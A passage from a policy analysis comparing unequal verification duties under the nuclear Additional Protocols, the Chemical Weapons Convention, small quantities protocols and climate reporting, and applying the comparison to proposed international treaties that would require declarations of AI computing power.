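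The total of 138 is weak evidence about why later states joined. Recent additions include Timor-Leste, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guinea and Somalia, none of which has a nuclear industry that could lose contracts to a lightly inspected British or Russian competitor. At the end of 2024, 99 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had reduced duties because they held little or no nuclear material. Of those 182 states, 137 had protocols, so at least 54 had both a protocol and reduced duties. These states had much less reason than Germany or Japan to care whether the five carried a similar burden.

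Other causes could also explain the growth. The IAEA has a plan of action to encourage states to join, and Japan organises a group of governments that promotes the protocol. The protocols of the five hardly changed between 2014 and 2024, while 19 more states brought an Additional Protocol into force. The example of the five may still have helped, but nobody can tell how many states would have joined without it.

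The total shows that unequal terms did not stop most countries from accepting a protocol. It does not show that the participation of the five nuclear-weapon states persuaded them, or settle whether the terms are fair. Small states may accept an unequal agreement because refusing would gain them nothing.

Brazil, one of the states that have stayed out, has its own uranium enrichment industry and has told the IAEA that it plans to use safeguarded nuclear material to power naval vessels. The agency would learn much more from a Brazilian protocol than from several protocols in countries without any nuclear plants.

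### The complaint of unequal treatment

Most members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, hold that joining the protocol should remain voluntary. In a working paper for a 2025 meeting to prepare for the next treaty review, the movement wrote that "voluntary undertakings shall not be turned into legal safeguards obligations". It also called on the nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards. The movement wants every state to have the same legal duty, set at the level of the comprehensive agreement, and each government to decide whether to do more.

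Brazil made a similar argument at the same meeting, calling the protocol voluntary and saying that Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not be overturned. Article III requires safeguards on nuclear material but does not mention an Additional Protocol, which did not exist when states joined the treaty. A government that accepted the treaty's inequality in 1970 can therefore reasonably say that it never agreed to widen that inequality.

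Brazil also cited Action 30 of the plan that the treaty's parties adopted by consensus at their 2010 review conference. It says that comprehensive safeguards and Additional Protocols should apply universally once nuclear weapons have been completely eliminated. Brazil reads this as support for keeping the protocol voluntary until then. Action 30 does not say that non-nuclear-weapon states should wait for disarmament before joining, but by adopting it the parties conceded that the protocol cannot be a universal rule while five states remain outside the ordinary system.

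Egypt has also stayed out, although in 1996 it asked for safeguards to apply to all states without discrimination. Its complaint is at least as much about Israel, which never joined the treaty and has one research reactor under safeguards. More generous protocols from the five would probably not be enough to change Egypt's position.

Iran told the 2025 meeting that nobody could demand commitments beyond a comprehensive agreement. The argument is legally similar to Brazil's, but Iran is a poor advocate for it. According to the IAEA, at the end of 2024 Iran had still not explained man-made uranium particles found at two undeclared locations. The protocol is meant to help resolve such questions.

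Complaints also come from states that accepted the protocol. Indonesia has a protocol in force and has received the broader conclusion, but it told the 2025 meeting that there was a "fundamental incompatibility" in exempting any nuclear material or facility from safeguards under a protocol. In 2013 the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of non-nuclear-weapon states that includes Japan and Germany, asked the nuclear-weapon states to put more of their facilities under safeguards to make the system less discriminatory. These governments did not need an excuse for staying out, so their complaints carry more weight than Iran's.

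#### Who is pressing for the standard?

Some of the five press other states to meet a standard that they do not meet themselves, though critics often accuse all five of this. Hiroshima Prefecture lists the United States, Britain and France, but not China, among the countries that call the protocol an integral part of the safeguards system and want every state to have one. Russia praises the protocol but maintains that concluding one is voluntary, which is close to the Non-Aligned Movement's position.

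The charge fits Britain and France best, because their protocols leave out most of the domestic work that they want other states to declare. It is weaker against the United States, which accepted every item, subject to its exclusion. Russia and China have the narrowest protocols but press other states less to accept the full one. They still benefit when other states accept it.

American pressure has not been entirely consistent either. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would permit inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared nuclear sites. The Model Additional Protocol also covers undeclared places. A holdout could reasonably ask why it should accept the full Model if the United States settles for less from a partner.

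Diplomats have partly obscured the disagreement with careful wording. Japan and the European Union call a comprehensive agreement with a protocol the current verification standard. A 2025 resolution of the IAEA's General Conference instead called the two instruments "the enhanced verification standard for that State", which lets supporters cite a standard and opponents reply that it applies only to a state that already has both. The resolution encouraged other states to adopt both, while acknowledging that this is each state's sovereign decision.

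### The replies, and what they leave unanswered

Defenders of the five reply that it is pointless to verify that a state has not acquired nuclear weapons when the treaty allows it to have them. The way the IAEA plans its inspections bears this out. For a state with the broader conclusion, analysts first work out the possible paths to a bomb, such as diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. They then estimate how long each path would take:

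| Path | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Near term | Two years or less |
| Medium term | Between two and five years |
| Long term | Five years or more |

The IAEA checks shorter paths, and those involving more sensitive material such as separated plutonium, more often and more intensively. By mid-2025 it had used its latest version of this method for 45 states. It planned to adapt the method for other states with comprehensive agreements before assessing whether it could apply to the nuclear-weapon states. The analysis would make little sense for those five states because they already have nuclear weapons.

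The same method partly answers the complaint of discrimination. The IAEA argues that it can distinguish between states without discriminating because it bases its effort on a state's technical capabilities, its safeguards agreement and the kind of conclusion already drawn about it. This is persuasive for technical capabilities, because two countries with similar enrichment plants should get similar attention. It is less persuasive for safeguards agreements, because the kind of agreement a state has depends partly on whether it tested a bomb before 1967.

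Another, more practical reply is that inspection money is better spent elsewhere. An inspector who spends a week at an American power station cannot spend it looking for undeclared work in another country. The agency's workload is already growing as more countries turn to nuclear power, and the agency designed its latest inspection plans to stay within existing resources. These are good reasons not to inspect every civil plant in the five nuclear-weapon states.

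They do not justify omitting items from a declaration. The IAEA could file a French list of domestic centrifuge research at almost no cost and ignore it if it proved useless. Preparing the list would cost France something, but German companies already bear that cost. The five states could also pay for additional inspections of their own plants, so the agency's budget need not limit the number of inspections.

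Japan argues for the protocol by pointing to what other countries gain from it. Shimizu told the IAEA's Board that without a protocol the agency cannot credibly assure anyone that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, and that states should not forget the lessons of the early 1990s. If Brazil stays out, its neighbours lack that assurance. Britain's omission of its domestic research deprives no one of a similar assurance, since Britain is already known to have nuclear weapons. A state that refuses the protocol in protest at the five therefore mostly harms its own neighbours.

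This is the best reason for a non-nuclear-weapon state to join despite the inequality, but it does not answer the complaint about disarmament. The protocol gives inspectors more ways to check that non-nuclear-weapon states are keeping their promise not to acquire weapons, but no inspectorate checks whether the five are keeping their promise to negotiate towards disarmament. More IAEA visits to civil power stations in the five would not change that. A fairer counterpart would be some way for other states to examine what the five have done to keep their promise.

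### The 2026 review conference

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty discussed such an arrangement at their review conference in New York, which ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026. These conferences normally aim for a final document that every party can accept. On 21 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a shortened draft. It proposed that each review conference hold a plenary session for each of the five nuclear-weapon states, where other parties could question that state about its national report. The United Nations disarmament office would collect the questions and circulate them in advance. In *One Day To Go*, Elbahtimy (2026) called this the most concrete element in the draft and noted that the five had been reluctant to accept such a procedure.

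The sessions could have covered safeguards as well as arsenals. In their reports for the previous conference, France and Britain had described which of their civil plants were open to international inspection. Another party could have asked France why its protocol omits exempt material, or asked Russia how often it had used its exception for national interests. The answers might have been evasive, and the five would not have had to declare anything more to the IAEA, but they would have had to explain in public the choices they could make alone under the 1997 foreword.

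The European Union refers to a joint working paper presented at the conference, *Strengthening the IAEA Safeguards*, which made the familiar call to promote comprehensive safeguards agreements and additional protocols everywhere. The conference did not settle whether the protocol is a general standard or a voluntary addition.

The president weakened the disarmament text in search of agreement. According to Elbahtimy, an earlier draft included a statement regretting the suspension of New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and a request that both countries keep to its limits. The draft of 21 May did not mention the treaty. The president also replaced a passage urging the five to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war with one that only called on them to "explore voluntary measures" to reduce risks. These changes gave critics more reason to say that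 demands on non-nuclear-weapon states are growing while those on the five shrink.

The concessions were not enough. Viet produced another version, but the conference closed without consensus (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, 2026). According to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), this was the first time three review conferences in a row had failed. Viet called the result "disastrous for this regime" (Arms Control Today, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).

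The dispute over unequal safeguards does not seem to have caused the failure. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* blames the U.S.-Iran quarrel over Iran's nuclear activities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that several countries were prepared to obstruct agreement and that the five were divided, whereas Russia alone blocked it in 2022. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of how strongly other states feel about the protocols.

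It left the 2010 action plan as the last one that a review conference had agreed. Action 30 of that plan contains the sentence that Brazil quotes, and also calls for wider safeguards at peaceful facilities in the nuclear-weapon states, as economically as possible and within the IAEA's resources. In 2024, ten such facilities were under safeguards.

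## Treaties that set duties by holdings or capacity

The five nuclear-weapon states have lighter inspection duties than countries without nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead places heavier duties on states that hold chemical weapons, which must declare more, admit more inspectors and pay the inspectors' costs. The IAEA requires less of states with almost no nuclear material, and the UN climate treaties have required more of rich countries, which produced the largest share of past emissions.

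### Chemical weapons: holders declare more and pay for it

The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 parties. They all accept the same ban on making, holding or using chemical weapons, and none may attach reservations to the convention's articles. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that they comply. The text, which the Australian Government's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act* (1994) reprints as a schedule, gives extra duties to any party that owns chemical weapons, called a possessor state:

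- It declares the location, quantity and contents of its stockpile within 30 days of joining, with a general plan for destroying it.
- It declares any plant that has produced chemical weapons since 1 January 1946.
- It sends the OPCW a detailed plan before each year of destruction and a report afterwards.
- It lets inspectors stay at its destruction plants while they operate.
- It pays for the destruction and normally for the inspectors' work too.

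These duties are based on what a state holds and the danger it poses. Eight states have declared stockpiles: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and one that OPCW documents do not name, widely understood to be South Korea. The United States and Russia had the same duties as Albania. India, which rejects the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, declared a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes and finished destroying it in 2009.

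Duties can also depend on past conduct. A state that left chemical weapons on another country's territory has to destroy them, so Japan is still paying to dig up and destroy shells that its army abandoned in China before 1945.

A state becomes a possessor under the Chemical Weapons Convention if it has a stockpile of chemical weapons when it joins. Syria, for example, had about 1,300 tonnes when it joined in 2013. A state stops being a possessor once the OPCW has verified that all its chemical weapons have been destroyed.

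#### Industry declares by tonnage

A civil chemical plant's declaration duties depend on which chemicals it makes and how much. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sorts toxic chemicals and their ingredients into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no civil use, Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics.

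NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, lists the declaration thresholds in *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-2* and *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-3*. Its *Thresholds* gives the higher thresholds for inspection.

| Chemicals | A plant site declares above (per year) | Routine inspections start above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any amount, except at laboratories making under 100 grams for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Every declared facility |
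| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 test covers the previous three calendar years and the year ahead, so a plant cannot escape declaration by stopping for a year. It counts chemicals that a plant processes or consumes as well as those it produces. The Schedule 3 test counts only production, in the previous year or the next.

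A state may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, an absolute limit. According to WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, states may transfer these chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons.

The convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, even in amounts below the declaration thresholds. The schedules determine what states declare and what inspectors check. This division is sensible because the schedules are slow to change. According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), the parties first amended them in 2019, 22 years after the convention entered into force. That amendment added the Soviet-developed Novichok nerve agents, more than a year after someone had used one in Salisbury, England.

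Countries with large chemical industries file more declarations, but they do not receive proportionally more inspections. For Schedule 3 plants and plants making other organic chemicals, the convention caps the combined number of inspections in a country each year at 3 plus 5% of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 40 sites can therefore receive at most five inspections a year, or one for every eight sites, while a country with 1,000 sites can receive at most 20, or one for every 50. The cap protects big producers, including some of the most powerful parties to the convention.

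#### How the United States and Russia fared

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States almost 28,000, together more than nine-tenths of the world's declared total. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave states with chemical weapons ten years to destroy them, with intermediate deadlines for the most dangerous weapons, and allowed extensions of up to five more years.

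| Share of the most dangerous weapons destroyed | Original deadline | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | 1997 | 2003 |
| 20% | April 2002 | 2001 | 2007 |
| 45% | April 2004 | 2007 | 2009 |
| All | April 2007, or April 2012 at the latest | July 2023 | September 2017 |

Russia was short of money and depended on foreign aid, and it opened its first destruction plant only in December 2002. In the United States, people living near the depots opposed incineration, and Congress ordered the army to look for other methods. The last two American plants, in Colorado and Kentucky, started work years after the original deadline, and the programme cost around $40 billion. Possessors were also slow to reimburse the OPCW for verification, which contributed to a shortage of funds in 2001 that forced it to cut back inspections.

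Neither country faced a penalty for being late. In December 2011, the parties voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let possessors that missed the final deadline continue destroying their weapons under closer scrutiny. They had to set a planned completion date and report regularly on their progress. This was probably the right choice, because a formal finding of violation would not have sped up the destruction. But it also showed other parties that the two largest possessors could miss a deadline that the convention did not allow anyone to extend.

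The delays did less damage than doubts about whether declarations were complete. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, the Novichok attack in Salisbury nearly killed a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Syria's declaration also had gaps that inspectors spent years trying to resolve. The OPCW can watch a state destroy what it has declared, but the possessor duties give a dishonest state a reason to declare less than it has. Any party may demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another party's territory, but none has.

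The United States also made an exception for itself in domestic law, although the convention's ban on reservations had kept a national security exclusion out of the treaty. Its 1998 act implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad. The other parties never agreed to either provision.

### Small quantities protocols: less reporting for states with little material

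A small quantities protocol, added to a comprehensive safeguards agreement, suspends most of the agreement's detailed reporting and inspection rules while a state has little or no nuclear material. A state qualifies based on its holdings, but limited capacity is part of the reason for the concession. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013) notes that such a state may have only two people mainly responsible for safeguards, who may also have other jobs.

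To qualify, a state must stay within all of these limits:

- one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, after weighting
- ten tonnes of natural uranium, together with depleted uranium above 0.5% enrichment
- twenty tonnes of more depleted uranium
- twenty tonnes of thorium

Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts at its weight multiplied by the enrichment, and less enriched uranium at its weight multiplied by five times the square of the enrichment. For fuel enriched to 5%, the multiplier is 5 × 0.05², or 0.0125, so a state could have 80 kilograms before reaching the one-kilogram limit. At 90% enrichment, near weapons grade, it could have about 1.1 kilograms.

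#### Why the Board changed the text

The original standard text of the small quantities protocol, from 1974, suspended a state's duty to submit an initial report listing all its nuclear material, as well as the IAEA's right to inspect. The agency therefore had no way to confirm that a state was under the limits. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains that the agency granted a protocol unless it had information that cast doubt on the state's eligibility.

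Under the original text, fuller duties also began too late for a growing nuclear programme. A state kept its light duties until it put nuclear material into a facility such as a reactor, and it did not have to provide the facility's design until 180 days before that. It could build an entire reactor while the agency had no right under the safeguards agreement to inspect the site.

The IAEA's secretariat raised these problems in its safeguards report for 2003. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Closes Safeguards Loophole* (2005) describes two remedies that Director General ElBaradei proposed to the Board. He preferred to abolish the protocols, which would have required every state to submit regular accounting reports and accept routine inspections. The Board instead kept the protocols and tightened their text on 20 September 2005. The final version suspended two more requirements than ElBaradei's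 draft did, because the agency did not want small states to think it was covertly adding new duties.

| | Original text (1974) | Revised text (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report on nuclear material | Suspended | Due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the text takes effect |
| Inspections | Suspended | The IAEA may check the initial report and make special inspections |
| New facility | Design due 180 days before nuclear material arrives | Notice due as soon as the state decides to build |
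| What ends the protocol | Exceeding a limit, or putting material in a facility | Exceeding a limit, or deciding to build a facility |

The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) records that the Board would approve only the revised text from then on. The Board could not rewrite protocols already in force because they were agreements with individual states, so the agency had to ask each government to exchange letters.

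#### How many states still use the old text

The IAEA (2005) counted 76 states with a protocol in force at the time of the decision. By April 2022, 26 of 96 states still had the original text, according to Mayhew and Pirnavskaia. On 30 June 2025, 13 states had the original text and 86 had the revised one. Adopting the revised text mostly requires paperwork, but an unfamiliar request can go unanswered for years in a country with no nuclear industry. At the end of 2021, a quarter of states with operative protocols had not named a contact for safeguards.

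The IAEA normally bases its yearly conclusion about a state on the state's reports, IAEA inspections and outside information. The original text provides for neither reports nor inspections, so the agency draws no conclusion for states that still have it. Withholding a conclusion is one of the few ways the agency can put pressure on these states. In June 2026 the European Union also urged them to change, as did Australia in *Agenda item 5(c)* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026).

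Most of the states that were slow to change have no nuclear plants, so the gap probably matters little in practice. Saudi Arabia was the worrying exception because it was building its first reactor and wanted to enrich uranium eventually, and its crown prince had said that it would develop nuclear weapons if Iran did, according to VOA. In July 2024, it asked to give up its protocol. By then its small research reactor in Riyadh was nearly complete, and putting nuclear material into it would have ended the exemptions anyway, as The Algemeiner's *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities* explains. The protocol ended on 31 December 2024, according to IAEA's *An agreement by Exchange of Letters with the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2024). Under the revised text, Saudi Arabia would have lost its light duties when it decided to build the reactor.

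### Climate reporting: from a fixed list to common rules

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change divides its parties using lists of named countries. Annex I lists developed countries, including Russia and other former communist states in Europe. Annex II is a shorter list of the richer members, which also have to provide money. The division is based on past contribution to emissions and on capacity. The preamble says that developed countries produced the largest share of past and current emissions, and the convention asks them to take the lead.

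The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change requires all parties to report their greenhouse gas emissions, but the requirements differ widely. Annex I countries submit a full inventory every year, and teams of experts review it. Other countries had to submit a first report within three years of joining or of receiving funding for it, though the least developed countries could submit theirs whenever they chose. Annex II countries pay the agreed full cost of developing countries' reports.

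The parties to the UN climate convention can add a country to its annexes, or remove one, only with that country's approval. Malta and Cyprus moved into Annex I after joining the European Union, and Turkey persuaded the parties to take it off Annex II in 2002. South Korea, Singapore and Qatar grew rich but stayed outside Annex I. China became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006, when its only official inventory, sent in 2004, covered emissions in 1994. It sent its second in 2012, covering 2005.

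The division also lost the system American support. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that set new emission limits for developed countries without new commitments from developing ones in the same period. Later that year the Kyoto Protocol set limits for developed countries alone, and the United States never ratified it. The Senate objected to the limits rather than to reporting duties, but the same list of countries determined both.

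#### Common rules with flexibility

The Paris Agreement of 2015 stopped using the lists to set reporting duties. Every party now reports every two years, with the first report due by the end of 2024, though the least developed countries and small island states may choose their own timing. A developing country that lacks the capacity to follow some of the detailed rules can use easier versions of them.

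| | Standard rule | Easier version |
|---|---|---|
| Gases | Seven | At least carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide |
| Years covered | Every year from 1990 | The base year of the country's climate target, and every year from 2020 |
| Latest year | No more than two years before the report | No more than three years before |
| Share of emissions that the main sources must account for | 95% | 85% |

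Developed countries still have one extra duty, to report the climate finance they provide. The agreement does not define "developed" or "developing", and it sets no income or emissions threshold for moving a country from one group to the other.

Under the climate treaty, a developing country decides for itself whether it needs an easier rule. It has to identify the rule, explain what capacity it lacks and estimate when that capacity will improve, but reviewers may not question whether it needs the concession. The nuclear-weapon states gained a similar freedom in 1997 to identify their own measures. The climate version is better because a country has to give its reasons, and other countries can see whether it keeps to its timetable.

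#### American participation

The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. Earlier that month, President Donald Trump had also ordered it to leave the 1992 convention. A withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year after the UN receives formal notice, so the United States remains a party, with the duties of an Annex I country, until at least January 2027. It missed the April 2025 deadline for its yearly inventory.

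Changes of president explain these departures much better than the heavier duties of developed countries do. The United States stayed in the 1992 convention for more than three decades despite its unequal lists, and it has twice left the Paris Agreement, whose reporting rules are far more equal. Common rules may have made it easier for the United States to join that agreement, but they did not prevent it from leaving.

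### Status-based and threshold-based tiers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1992 climate convention have status-based tiers. The tonnage rules for chemical plants and the limits in small quantities protocols are threshold-based because they apply to any state or site above a stated quantity. The duties of chemical weapons possessors are also threshold-based, since they apply to any state that has even one chemical weapon.

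A status-based tier requires no measurement. Nobody has to inspect Japan to find out whether it is in Annex I, and Japan could not leave the list by concealing a power station. But such a tier becomes outdated, as the climate lists did, because countries that benefit from an old classification have little reason to give it up and both treaties let them keep it.

When duties depend on holdings or capacity, a state can end them by reducing what it has. Albania did this in 2007, when it destroyed its chemical weapons and stopped being a possessor, as the other parties wanted. But somebody has to measure the holdings, and states near a threshold have a reason to understate them. A company that makes 50 tonnes of phosgene at one site has to declare it, but not if it splits production equally between two sites, because 25 tonnes is below the threshold. A rule based on the number of AI accelerators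 in a building could be avoided in the same way.

The 1974 safeguards text was the worst design because it set a threshold and allowed nobody to check it. The 2005 revision is the best model among these cases because inspectors can check what a state reports and the stricter duties begin before the danger exists.

Thresholds are also easier to defend as fair, since the same rule applies to everyone, but negotiators can choose a number with particular countries in mind. A special duty for any state with more than 25,000 tonnes of chemical agents would have applied only to Russia and the United States. The limit of 20 inspections instead spares the countries with the largest industries. A fixed class can also favour or burden powerful countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires less inspection in the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals, while the 1992 climate convention requires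 more reporting from rich countries.

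## What AI proposals and current talks ask of leading AI powers

If states had to declare their AI computing power, the United States would have far more to declare than any other country. Of the computing power added worldwide since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and about 18% in all other countries combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which tracks the industry through customs and production records. The American lead is still growing. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that the United States took 78% of the new computing power in the first half of 2026.

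China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their combined performance, because American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese companies. China's share would be almost twice as large under a treaty that counted chips as under one that counted performance. An older estimate by Epoch AI, for May 2025, gave China 15% of the performance of large chip clusters and the United States about three-quarters.

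Researchers usually measure performance in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and says it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a country's stock grew at that rate, its yearly declaration would cover less than a third of its capacity by the time the next one was due.

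China would also have its own reason to declare too little. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total. A complete Chinese declaration would include hardware smuggled in violation of American law, and might help American officials find the suppliers.

Trade records offer one way to catch such gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI could spot the difference because each country keeps its own figures. Under the nuclear protocols, an importer only confirms the equipment exports that the supplier has already reported, so nobody would have noticed such a gap. An AI agreement would work better if the exporter and the importer each reported every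 large shipment independently.

The United States could at least compile its own declaration easily, because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of that computing power was abroad.

### Who would declare, and from what size

Several groups of researchers have designed international rules for AI computing power. Many of the thresholds in these rules are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model.

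*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplies the text of a treaty and defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that could stop the largest training runs everywhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) leaves the rules to governments and works out how states could check compliance.

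| Proposal | Aim | What states or companies declare | Threshold | Duties of leading powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Assure governments that nobody trains the most advanced AI unsafely or in secret | Planned training runs, security measures, safety tests, large data centres and transfers of top chips | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | The same as other members, but China would probably stay outside |
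| Scher and colleagues | Prevent superintelligence until the world can develop it safely | Chip clusters and planned training runs, with code and data | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents; training above 10²² FLOP | The same declarations, but the United States and China pay the budget and hold vetoes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Stop training runs above a ceiling | Chips, components and their users, in a global registry | Figures they cite include 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster | The ceiling is global |
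| Baker and colleagues | Let states check compliance with rules they have agreed | Models, data, code and how the chips were used | Thousands of AI chips used for several months | Whatever the rules require; the methods suit any state working at this scale |

None of the thresholds is specific to a country, but they would affect very different numbers of countries. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a cluster needs about 100,000 of them to reach 10²⁰. Few sites are that big, and most are probably American. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In practice, the 10²⁰ threshold would therefore create duties only for the leading AI powers. The threshold of sixteen H100s would create duties for nearly every country, because that many cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university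 or a medium-sized company in many countries could afford.

Scher and colleagues set the declaration threshold at 16 H100 chips partly to fit their limits on training. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10²². At a realistic but optimistic speed, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years of continuous running. Someone with slightly fewer chips than the threshold could therefore evade the approval rule far more quickly than they could break the ban.

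Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the ban's limit. Developers could keep running existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

The thresholds in the two proposals would also move in opposite directions. Belfield wants his to rise as training runs grow, so that it only ever covers a few companies. Scher and colleagues expect theirs to need lowering, because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. In an emergency, the head of their agency could lower a threshold immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. This is far quicker than revising the nuclear equipment list. A lower threshold could also create new duties for states with modest computing power, even if they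 had bought no more chips.

### Equal declarations, with two countries in charge

The draft treaty requires the same declaration from the leading powers as from every other party. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party must register its chip clusters, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It must update the register at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own borders, and wait for approval. The United States would have to do this for most of the world's AI computing power.

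The rule on training is even more intrusive. Before starting a run above 10²² FLOP, a developer must report its training code and data, then get written approval at the site from both American and Chinese inspectors. An American company would thus need permission from a Chinese inspector in its own data centre, which goes far beyond anything the five nuclear-weapon states accepted in their protocols.

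But the United States and China would also run the system. They would be the only initial members of an Executive Council that sets policy, appoints the head of the technical agency and approves short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. Each could veto the agency's decisions. The Council could add members and amend the treaty by consensus among its members, while other parties could only recommend amendments. Brazil, for example, would have no say over a medium-sized American training run, although a Brazilian laboratory would need American and Chinese approval for a run of that size.

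Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that it reflects who matters in AI and that a small council can react faster. Both points are reasonable, since an agreement that either country rejected would fail. Their comparison of the Council with the IAEA's Board of Governors is weaker, because the Board has 35 members, most of which have no nuclear weapons.

In return for their control, the United States and China would pay the agency's regular budget, much as possessors of chemical weapons normally pay for their own inspections. This is the clearest extra burden on the leaders, but some of the practical burden would fall on small holders. A big data centre could stay where it is, under its existing owner, while a small cluster might have to move into a larger facility, and its owner would then use it remotely. A country with many small clusters could therefore face more disruption than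 one with a few very large ones.

Any party leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and then either transfer its chip clusters to a place approved by the Council or make them permanently unusable. These terms cover the United States and China on paper, but it is difficult to see who would make either comply.

#### Chips in exchange for safeguards

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement relies on trade rather than a ruling council. Members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that the new agency had not found compliant, much as Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes safeguards a condition of nuclear supply. The chip supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so Belfield thinks the agreement needs only a small group to participate actively. A first registry could work with reports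 from six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

Members of the agreement would have to track their own most advanced chips and follow the agency's standards, which is more than the nuclear-weapon states owe under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the penalty would fall unequally. Losing access to imported chips would be a disaster for a country that makes none, while the exporters, led by the United States, would decide on each other's access.

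China would probably not belong to the agency. Belfield cites antagonism between China and the United States, Chinese objections to the export controls and fears of espionage, and considers an agency made up of American allies more likely. Such an agency would receive declarations covering most of the world's AI computing power but none from China, the second-largest holder. American companies would also have to follow rules that their main foreign rivals could ignore.

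Belfield acknowledges that critics may see the scheme as unfairly dividing states that are allowed a dangerous capability from states that are not. He expects complaints from large chip importers without strong AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He replies that existing export controls shut countries out, whereas his agreement would give them a way back in. This is a fair answer to China, which the controls already target, but a weak one to a country that can buy chips now and would have to meet a new condition.

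Another part of his plan would widen the divide. The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together, in partnership with companies, and would eventually bring the remaining projects into the partnership. This would come close to creating a fixed class of states with the right to build the most powerful AI, which a threshold alone would not do.

### Sensitive data centres

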